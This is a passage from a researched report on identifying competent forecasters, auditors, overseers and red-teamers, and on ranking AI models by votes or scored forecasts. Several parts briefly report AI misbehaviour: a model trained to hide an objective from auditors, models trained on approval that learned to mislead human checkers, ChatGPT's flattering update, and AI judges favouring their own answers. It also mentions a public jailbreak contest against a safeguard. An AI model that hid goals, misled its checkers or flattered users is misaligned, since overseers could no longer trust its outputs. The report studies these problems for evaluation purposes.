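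The organiser then counts where the true answers fall. With 20 calibration questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should on average have one answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Suppose an expert's counts are 3, 7, 6 and 4. A perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly only about 3% of the time, so this expert gets a statistical accuracy of about 0.03 and little weight. Experts could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones.

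In 49 panels run since 2006, the median of the combined forecast missed the true value by an average of 2.2 times that value when experts were weighted by performance, compared with 3.8 times when they were weighted equally. Both averages are this large because a few forecasts were wrong by enormous factors.

A fair test calculates the weights from some calibration questions and checks the combination on others. Cooke reports that performance weights also beat equal weights in such out-of-sample tests, but gives no separate figures for them. If the 2.2 comes from the same questions that set the weights, it overstates the method's performance. Cooke invented the method and so has a stake in the result. Cooke also doesn't compare performance weights with weights based on the experts' ratings of one another, which would be the most direct test of whether performance weights beat reputation.

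### Judging forecasters before the outcome is known

For questions that won't resolve for decades, or ever, an organiser can estimate forecasters' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. On yes-or-no questions, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the other members of a group are each right 65% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with another member on 59% of questions (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35), while someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 53%, so more agreement indicates greater accuracy. But if the others are right only 40% of the time, the figures become 44% and 48%, and the worse forecaster agrees more often.

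Kurvers and colleagues (2019) measured similarity in this way and, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein, found rank correlations with accuracy of between 0.56 and 0.84. The correlations are between similarity and accuracy on the same questions, which is an easier test than predicting accuracy on new ones.

A related measure for probability forecasts, the proxy score, is the Brier score with the group's combined forecast in place of the outcome. In the Good Judgment Project data, people whose forecasts were close to the group's on one set of questions were also more accurate on a different set, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was still 0.52 with only each person's first forecast on each question. In a smaller study of 175 forecasters and 11 events, the correlation was 0.66 when closeness to the group and accuracy were measured on the same questions, and 0.44 when they were measured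 on different ones.

Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, used agreement to find the experts among 70 students who predicted the final order of 32 American football teams. In their statistical model, each student's ranking was the same underlying order plus a different amount of noise, which they estimated from how the rankings agreed. This estimate correlated at 0.72 with accuracy, compared with about 0.3 for the students' ratings of their own expertise. For a television contest that almost nobody claimed to know about, the estimate correlated at 0.40 with accuracy.

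Peer prediction methods score people by comparing their reports with other people's. In one version, the Bayesian Truth Serum, people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. Suppose a group is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% say yes when the group expected 75% to. "No" is then more popular than expected (40% rather than 25%), which suggests it is right, because people who know the capital is Canberra also know that others get this wrong. The method can therefore find a knowledgeable minority that a similarity score would penalise. Atanasov and Himmelstein could not test it on the Good Judgment Project's data because it needs an extra answer to each question.

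Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues tested in 2021, rewards people for predicting the combined forecast of another group, preferably one with a good track record. A forecaster who can't guess what the other group will say does best by working out the answer carefully, assuming the others will do the same. This makes it possible to pay people for careful answers to questions about the next century. But a forecaster who thinks the other group is wrong earns more by predicting the group's answer than by giving the one they believe.

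All these methods can fail if people see the consensus first, because anyone who copied it would get a perfect proxy score. The organiser therefore has to collect everyone's answers before showing any of them. Agreement can also mislead when the panel as a whole is inaccurate. In Cooke's data, experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be better calibrated in accurate panels but worse calibrated in inaccurate ones.

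### Habits, tests and written reasoning

Better forecasters also tend to change their forecasts often and by small amounts. An organiser can observe this before any question resolves, though not from a single forecast. Cognitive tests require no forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared these signals on the same 515 people, although not everyone had taken every test. The gain in the table is the formula's estimate of how much more accurate the top tenth on each signal would later be, in standard deviations of accuracy scores.

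| Signal | Correlation with accuracy on other questions | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Closeness to the group's forecasts | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| Small updates | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Advanced degree | About 0 | About 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0 |

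These figures come from random halves of the questions. If past accuracy correlates at only 0.45 between seasons, its gain for the following year falls to 0.79. The correlations for closeness and updating may fall too.

Tetlock found that "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs", but among these volunteers a questionnaire that sorted people into the two types had no significant relation to accuracy. The questionnaire was a poor measure, since answers to its items were barely consistent with one another. Many people also now know that foxes are supposed to be better, and can answer accordingly.

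The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later US intelligence tournament, had one season with volunteers and one with paid online workers. Accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 among 326 volunteers and at 0.54 among 547 paid workers. Scores on individual intelligence tests correlated with accuracy at 0.15 to 0.30. In both seasons, once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests and demographics did. Among the volunteers, however, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than their past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved.

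A newer test may do much better than these. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). The test covers skills such as using base rates and updating on evidence, and includes some real forecasting questions, so it is partly a short track record. About two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer using that cut-off would have rejected the other third. A newsletter article, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters.

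Peer ratings of forecasters' written explanations are another fairly good signal of accuracy. In the tournament data that Karvetski and colleagues analysed, 141 forecasters had at least ten explanations rated by others, and their average rating correlated at 0.40 with accuracy. In a later study of 2,221 forecasters, the correlation was 0.33. These ratings predicted accuracy better than most intelligence tests did.

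Karvetski and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, score each explanation for 60 patterns, such as reasoning from past frequencies or oversimplifying. They combined these scores using weights from other data. The combined scores correlated with accuracy at 0.50 in the first group and 0.46 in the second, although in the first group the advantage over human ratings could be due to chance. Human raters liked long explanations, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The raters also largely ignored extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign in the statistical model.

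When Karvetski and colleagues compared signals from one season to the next, the language model's score correlated with accuracy at 0.55, about the same as the size of updates (0.57) but below the previous season's accuracy. The score was most useful for identifying weak forecasters. Writers who know what raises the score could imitate it, especially with AI to help them, and the people in these studies had no reason to try.

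### Averaging instead of choosing

If several people can answer the same question, there may be no need to find the best one. For example, if an ordinary forecaster's average squared error is 4, with 1 from mistakes that everyone shares and 3 from independent mistakes, the average of ten such people's forecasts has an error of 1 + 3/10 = 1.3. A forecaster with half the ordinary error, 2, would still be less accurate than that average. Averages were similarly hard to beat in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment and in most of Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

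Selecting better forecasters may still help because averaging can't remove the mistakes that forecasters share. If five better forecasters had a shared error of 0.5 and an independent error of 1.5, the error of their averaged forecast would be 0.5 + 1.5/5 = 0.8, which no number of ordinary forecasters could match. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, point out that a crowd is hard to beat where chance matters a lot, as in stock picking, but that a smart subgroup could beat it where some members are demonstrably more skilled. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small elite crowds outperformed larger ones in a large multi-year tournament.

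For each question, Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts, kept the 10 or 20 from the people who ranked highest on a signal, and compared their combined forecast with that of all 30. Ranking people by past accuracy or by the language model's score of their reasoning gave the clearest improvements. Improvement was harder to achieve with the median forecast than with the mean, because most wild guesses already have little effect on the median.

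The most accurate individuals aren't always the most useful members of a group. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose measuring how much each person changes the accuracy of the group's average forecast. Suppose three people give an event a 60%, 60% and 90% chance, and it happens. Their average is 70%, with a Brier score of 0.09. Without the third person it would be 60%, with a score of 0.16, so the third person improved the group's score by 0.07. Averaged over many questions, this measure rewards people who know something the others don't, and gives little credit to someone who is usually right but repeats what everyone else says.

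How the organiser combines the forecasts also matters. In Cooke's 40 largest panels, averaging the experts' middle values was barely better than picking an expert at random. One extreme estimate can distort a mean. If three experts say 10, 12 and 1,000,000, the mean is above 333,000 but the median is 12. Cooke advises looking for better experts rather than bigger crowds. Averaging also doesn't help people who must choose a single expert, such as a patient choosing a surgeon.

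### What reputation adds to a track record

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, write that past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy. A weaker signal can still be useful if it adds information that a forecaster's past accuracy doesn't provide, but few studies have tested whether reputation does.

Star analysts remained slightly more accurate than other analysts after Chan and colleagues adjusted for past accuracy, which is the best evidence that reputation can help predict accuracy even when past accuracy is known. Among political forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein fitted models that kept only the signals that improved predictions of accuracy. Education and self-rated expertise dropped out, even from the models that had no information about past accuracy, but neither signal measures reputation among clients or colleagues. Karvetski and colleagues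 had forecasters' ratings of one another's reasoning as well as past scores, but did not test whether the ratings improve predictions once the scores are known.

Reputation should improve predictions most when a forecaster's track record is unreliable. Suppose reputation correlates at 0.5 with true skill and is unrelated to the luck in past scores. Stock analysts' yearly accuracy has a reliability of about 0.08, so last year's record alone correlates at 0.08 with next year's accuracy, and adding reputation raises the correlation to about 0.15. If a record has a reliability of 0.70, adding the same reputation raises the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.71. The benefit would be smaller still if the people who award the reputation had already seen the scores.

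## Choosing people to oversee, audit and red-team AI systems

Several rules and agreements now require AI companies and their customers to find people who can judge AI systems, but few candidates have a scored record of doing so. Auditors check whether a company's safety controls work. Overseers watch a system in use and can stop it. Red-teamers try to make a system fail before other people do.

### What counts as competence in the rules

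Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The deadline implements an accord that company leaders signed with President Trump in September. The accord commits each company to having an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls are working, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. That clause sets no standard of competence for the auditor.

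Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies' minimum standards for their own controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose auditors a month before anyone knows what standards the auditors will check against.

From 2028, Illinois law will require developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical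 expertise in the safety of such models. The Act doesn't specify how a firm should demonstrate competence, and the clause doesn't require it to have ever found a fault. The audit covers compliance with the Act, not whether a model is dangerous, so a firm could be good at checking that a developer followed its published safety plan but poor at finding what the plan missed.

Illinois auditors will build up a record, but outsiders will struggle to judge how accurate it is. Developers must publish each audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. To tell whether a favourable report was right, a reader would also need to know what later went wrong at that company. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, but those reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's yearly summary will be anonymised and aggregated. State officials could therefore match incidents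 to earlier audits, but companies looking for a good auditor mostly couldn't.

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The law has no test of competence, but the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what a system's design must enable overseers to do. They should be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override it and stop the system. An employer could test most of these abilities, for instance by mixing wrong outputs with right ones and counting how many a candidate overrides.

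The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both, but many more will if the same blurry photographs mislead them both. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Its rules for high-risk uses apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

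### Specialists and forecasters on AI progress

People who oversee AI have to anticipate what the next model will be able to do. The most direct evidence on who does this well comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 follow-up.

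| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists gave these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were still very inaccurate. On the Olympiad question, forecasts equal to the two groups' averages would have Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters.

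All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are not four separate wins for the specialists. Someone who was simply enthusiastic about AI would have beaten both groups. But the table is still evidence against assuming that an excellent forecasting record on elections and wars carries over to AI.

The two groups disagreed even more about the distant future. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The follow-up did not show which group was more likely to be right, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relation to how worried they were. A company that chose only specialists, or only superforecasters, would also largely be choosing an opinion about the risk.

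In 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys specialists chosen largely for their standing, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and staff of AI companies, along with a group of superforecasters. In the early rounds the specialists and the superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the specialists tended to expect faster progress. Once enough of the panel's questions have resolved, researchers could compare each member's citations with their scores to see whether the most eminent specialists forecast better than the others, which the tournament left open.

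### When the client prefers a lenient auditor

Fund managers have some reason to value an accurate analyst, but an AI company may have reason to avoid a thorough auditor, who takes up its time, embarrasses it and perhaps delays a release. The second of the four premises, that people reward accuracy, may therefore be reversed here rather than merely weak. If popularity with clients correlated at −0.2 with skill at finding faults, the most popular tenth of auditors would on average be about 0.35 standard deviations worse than the mean at finding them.

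The Illinois Act removes some of the danger. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit clause doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year. The accord also requires an independent committee of each company's board to receive the auditors' reports (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If that committee chose the auditor, the people whose work is under review would have less influence, though directors also care about the company's share price.

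Some companies want strict auditors. A company that fears a disaster or a lawsuit gains from hearing about faults early, and may recommend an auditor because the last report was harsh. But an outsider can't tell this praise from praise for leniency.

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large the distortion can be (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the regulator. Among plants that kept this system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates in their smoke, but the figure was 59% according to independent measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

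The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Under these rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

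Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So their honesty depended a good deal on who paid them and who checked their work, and looking for more reputable auditors might have achieved little. The trial mostly tested the changes together, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the re-checks.

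Applying this to AI is an inference. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent, honest auditors may disagree about whether an AI company's monitoring is adequate. Still, a regulator or an industry fund could assign and pay auditors without settling such disagreements, and could have a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would work only among audit firms that had already shown they could do the job, and there may be few of those yet.

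### Red-teamers: invitations and scoreboards

AI companies often recruit red-teamers for their expertise in a relevant field. When OpenAI invited applications to its red-teaming network in 2023, it looked for demonstrated expertise in a field such as law, biology or cybersecurity, and did not require experience with AI. This makes sense for some tasks. A chemist can tell whether a chatbot's answer would be dangerous, and a lawyer can tell whether its legal advice is wrong, but someone who is only skilled at manipulating chatbots may not recognize either problem.

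Making a system fail is a different skill, and contests can measure it. In early 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a safeguard on one of its models. Of the 339 people who took part, only four got through all eight levels. A company that picked five participants at random would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the four. Persistence may explain part of their success, since participants could spend as long as they liked, but persistence is also useful in a red-teamer.

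Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, produce longer records. These are closer to a track record than to a reputation, because somebody has verified every finding. But targets differ in difficulty, so a bug hunter who picks badly defended ones will look better than one who spends a month on a hard one. Faster hunters also look better, since companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. A fair comparison would give everyone the same system and the same number of hours, and weight each finding by how serious it is.

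No study appears to have compared how red-teamers chosen for their standing and those chosen by their scores perform on the same system. The preference for scores is inferred from forecasting and surgery, where measured or directly observed work often predicted results better than standing did.

As with forecasters, the best individuals don't always make the best team. Suppose a test system has 100 planted faults. One red-teamer finds 60. A second finds 55, but the first also found 50 of them. A third finds only 30, but the first missed 25 of them. The first and second together find 65 faults, while the first and third find 85. Red-teamers invited from one circle of well-regarded people may know the same tricks, so a company should probably keep some places for people with unfamiliar methods.

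### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

Many oversight jobs consist mainly of reviewing AI outputs and catching the faulty ones. An employer can measure this skill directly by mixing seeded cases, which have known answers, into the real work, but this takes many seeded cases.

Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faults and another 90%. The second misses half as many, which could matter a great deal. The usual formula for the number of faulty cases each reviewer must see is

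n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good reviewers to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.9, n is about 200.

| Faulty cases per reviewer | Expected catches | Chance that the better reviewer scores higher | Chance that the difference is statistically significant |
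|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 and 18 | 75% | 14% |
| 50 | 40 and 45 | 90% | 29% |
| 100 | 80 and 90 | 97% | 51% |
| 200 | 160 and 180 | More than 99% | 80% |

An employer who only has to hire one of the two needs far fewer than 200 cases. After 50, the better reviewer will be ahead nine times out of ten. The larger number matters when someone needs to defend the result, for example to a regulator or a rejected candidate.

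Giving both reviewers the same cases can also reduce the number of cases needed to tell which reviewer is better. If they tend to miss the same difficult cases, the comparison is less noisy, because it depends only on the cases where their results differ. Suppose both reviewers catch the same 78% of the faults, the better one catches another 12% that the weaker one misses, and the weaker one catches 2% that the better one misses. About 110 shared cases are then enough. If their misses are unrelated, sharing the cases doesn't reduce the number needed.

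The test also needs sound outputs, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real outputs are faulty. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs will find 18 faults and raise 98 false alarms. A reviewer who catches 80% and wrongly flags 2% will find 16 faults and raise about 20 false alarms. Which reviewer is better depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

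Test scores may overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, where faults are rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered images, as airport baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The same may well happen to someone reading AI outputs all day. An employer can guard against this by occasionally adding test cases with known faults to the daily work, designed so that reviewers can't tell they are tests.

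Auditors too can be tested on models with planted flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but not see its inner workings or training data, did not. A poor result can therefore reflect poor access as well as poor skill, so a fair test would give every candidate the same access. A client would also need many such models, with different flaws, before it could rank audit firms with any confidence.

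### Where references still help

Some qualities, such as discretion, are hard to test. Auditors see trade secrets and unreleased models, and Illinois lets developers restrict the notes auditors take and the documents they remove. An employer can't repeatedly give a candidate chances to leak a secret and count how often they do. Former colleagues and clients have seen how the person behaved over years, including under pressure to soften a finding. The medical evidence offers some support for asking them, since supervisors' ratings of young doctors' professionalism and communication predicted later complaints better than such ratings predicted deaths. It is unknown whether this holds for AI auditors.

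When an employer asks about an auditor's reputation, a company that still respects the auditor after receiving a harsh report is a more convincing referee than one whose report found no problems. Regulators and researchers who later found out what the auditor had missed would be better still.

Reputation can also save money by shortening the list of people to test. If each case takes ten minutes, testing 100 candidates on 200 cases would take more than 3,300 hours, while testing ten would take about 330. But if reputation correlates at 0.2 with skill, discarding the less well-regarded half of the candidates will remove about 36% of the most skilled tenth. A cheap first round of 20 cases, open to anyone, would let some of those people qualify for the full test.

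## Choosing AI systems by users' votes or by scored judgment

Someone choosing an AI system for advice or forecasts can look at how much people like its answers, or at how often those answers turn out to be right. Popularity rankings of AI models are based on users' votes, like the client votes for stock analysts, except that the voters don't know which model wrote which answer. AI systems can build track records much faster than people because they can answer thousands of test questions in an afternoon.

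### How votes become a ranking

The best-known popularity ranking is LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, which began at UC Berkeley. A user types a question, two randomly selected anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*).

LMArena turns the votes into scores in much the same way as Mojon and colleagues scored law firms from lawsuits. If models A and B have scores S_A and S_B, the chance that a user prefers A is

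P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

If users prefer model A to model B in 64 of 100 votes, A's score is 100 points above B's. If they prefer B to a third model, C, in 60 of 100 votes, B is about 70 points above C. A is then about 170 points above C, and the formula predicts that users would prefer A to C 73% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. LMArena fits all the scores together, so each depends on how strong the model's opponents were. Small gaps matter little to a user, since a model with a 17-point lead would win only 52.4% of votes.

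### What wins votes besides being right

Users tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang of LMArena added differences in length, headings, bold type and lists to the ranking formula to estimate how users would have voted between answers of similar style. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, some small models that wrote long answers fell in the ranking, and several larger ones rose. LMArena later made a similar correction for cheerful tone and emojis. But a long answer may win because it is more complete, and then the correction removes some credit for real quality.

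Voters also judge correctness partly by appearance. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers written assertively. Few users of AI systems that search the web open the cited links, and Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that users preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not support the claims.

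### Publishing the best of many versions

A company can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 versions that Meta was privately testing on the Arena shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. To show that luck alone could raise the best score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

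LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, but a company that hides the lower score still gets the better rank. LMArena also says that its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that any company may submit as many versions as capacity allows.

The two sides disagree most about how much a company gains by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 or 20 versions, though their paper gives inconsistent figures. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of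 50 scores would on average be about 14 points too high. New votes then reduce this error. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Versions usually differ, however. If one wins because its makers gave it a chattier tone, fresh votes will confirm its lead. LMArena thinks it is good that testing helps companies find their best models, but the model that wins the most votes may not be the most accurate. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters.

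### Users' approval as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

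Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested users liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers in effect gave a peer rating of observed work, and it was a better warning than the users' vote. But this is one case, and testers probably have vague worries about many updates that turn out fine.

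In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and had people with limited time check the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

### How well votes track accuracy

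Votes still carry a good deal of information. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students fact-check and re-judge a sample of comparisons. The students agreed with the original voters 72 to 83% of the time, and with each other 79 to 90% of the time.

The most direct comparison with forecasting skill is in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the forecasting test of that name and found a correlation of about 0.7 between a model's Arena score and the accuracy of its forecasts. This is far higher than the correlation for client votes on stock analysts, probably because some AI models are much more capable than others, and those models both please users and forecast well.

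Most buyers choose among the leading models, which are more alike than models in general. If their Arena scores span only a third of the original range and nothing else changes, a correlation of 0.7 falls to about 0.3. The same problem made it hard to tell the top 50 hospitals apart by reputation. Votes therefore work reasonably well for ruling out weak models but poorly for choosing between the best two.

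### AI models as raters

Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers because it is cheaper than paying people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This shows that the model can predict votes, but not that it is a good judge of accuracy. Better evidence for AI judges comes from forecasting, where GPT-4o's scores for written reasoning predicted accuracy at least as well as people's ratings did.

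The surgeons who rated videos did not know whose work they were watching, but an AI judge may recognise its own writing even without a name on it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at telling its own text from other text, the more strongly it favoured its own.

A model might also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when they answered wrongly, they were more inclined than weaker models to prefer their own answer. Having them reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

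A panel of different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that in one data set, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match only a third of the time. So three AI judges that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

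### Persuasive answers

People who judge an AI by talking to it also have to resist being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had earlier tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They found that the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

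Neither study asked people to rate the AI's competence, so it is an inference that a persuasive system would also seem more competent than it is. The inference is reasonable because confident people gain status and credibility in much the same way. A system that can persuade someone to donate money can probably also get a favourable review from them.

Persuasion can help people find the truth if somebody argues the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two AI models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. This supports Goldman's suggestion that a novice can learn something from watching experts debate, but chatbot users normally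 hear only one side.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

A scored test doesn't rely on users' impressions, but it can mislead if its questions and answers are on the internet, because a model may have seen them in training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions in the style of a popular arithmetic test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, though the leading models' scores hardly fell.

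Forecasting tests can rule out this kind of leak by asking about events that haven't happened yet. For example, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) compares four models with a bookmaker on the tournament's 104 matches. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and generates the rest from databases of figures such as share prices.

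In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for evidence automatically and then combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often need judgment about one-off events.

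Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* again objects that the human benchmark dates from 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what an entrant would score by submitting that price as its forecast. Higher scores are better, and an uninformed guess scores about 50.

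| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

About three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better, so copying that price doesn't explain their results. After Dominus corrected for having tested 527 entries, neither had a significant lead over the newer price from the day forecasts were due. But other people had singled out both before the analysis, so it is fairer to test them separately, and in those tests both had a significant lead.

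A buyer also has to compare scores from the same day. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.

### Bots against professionals

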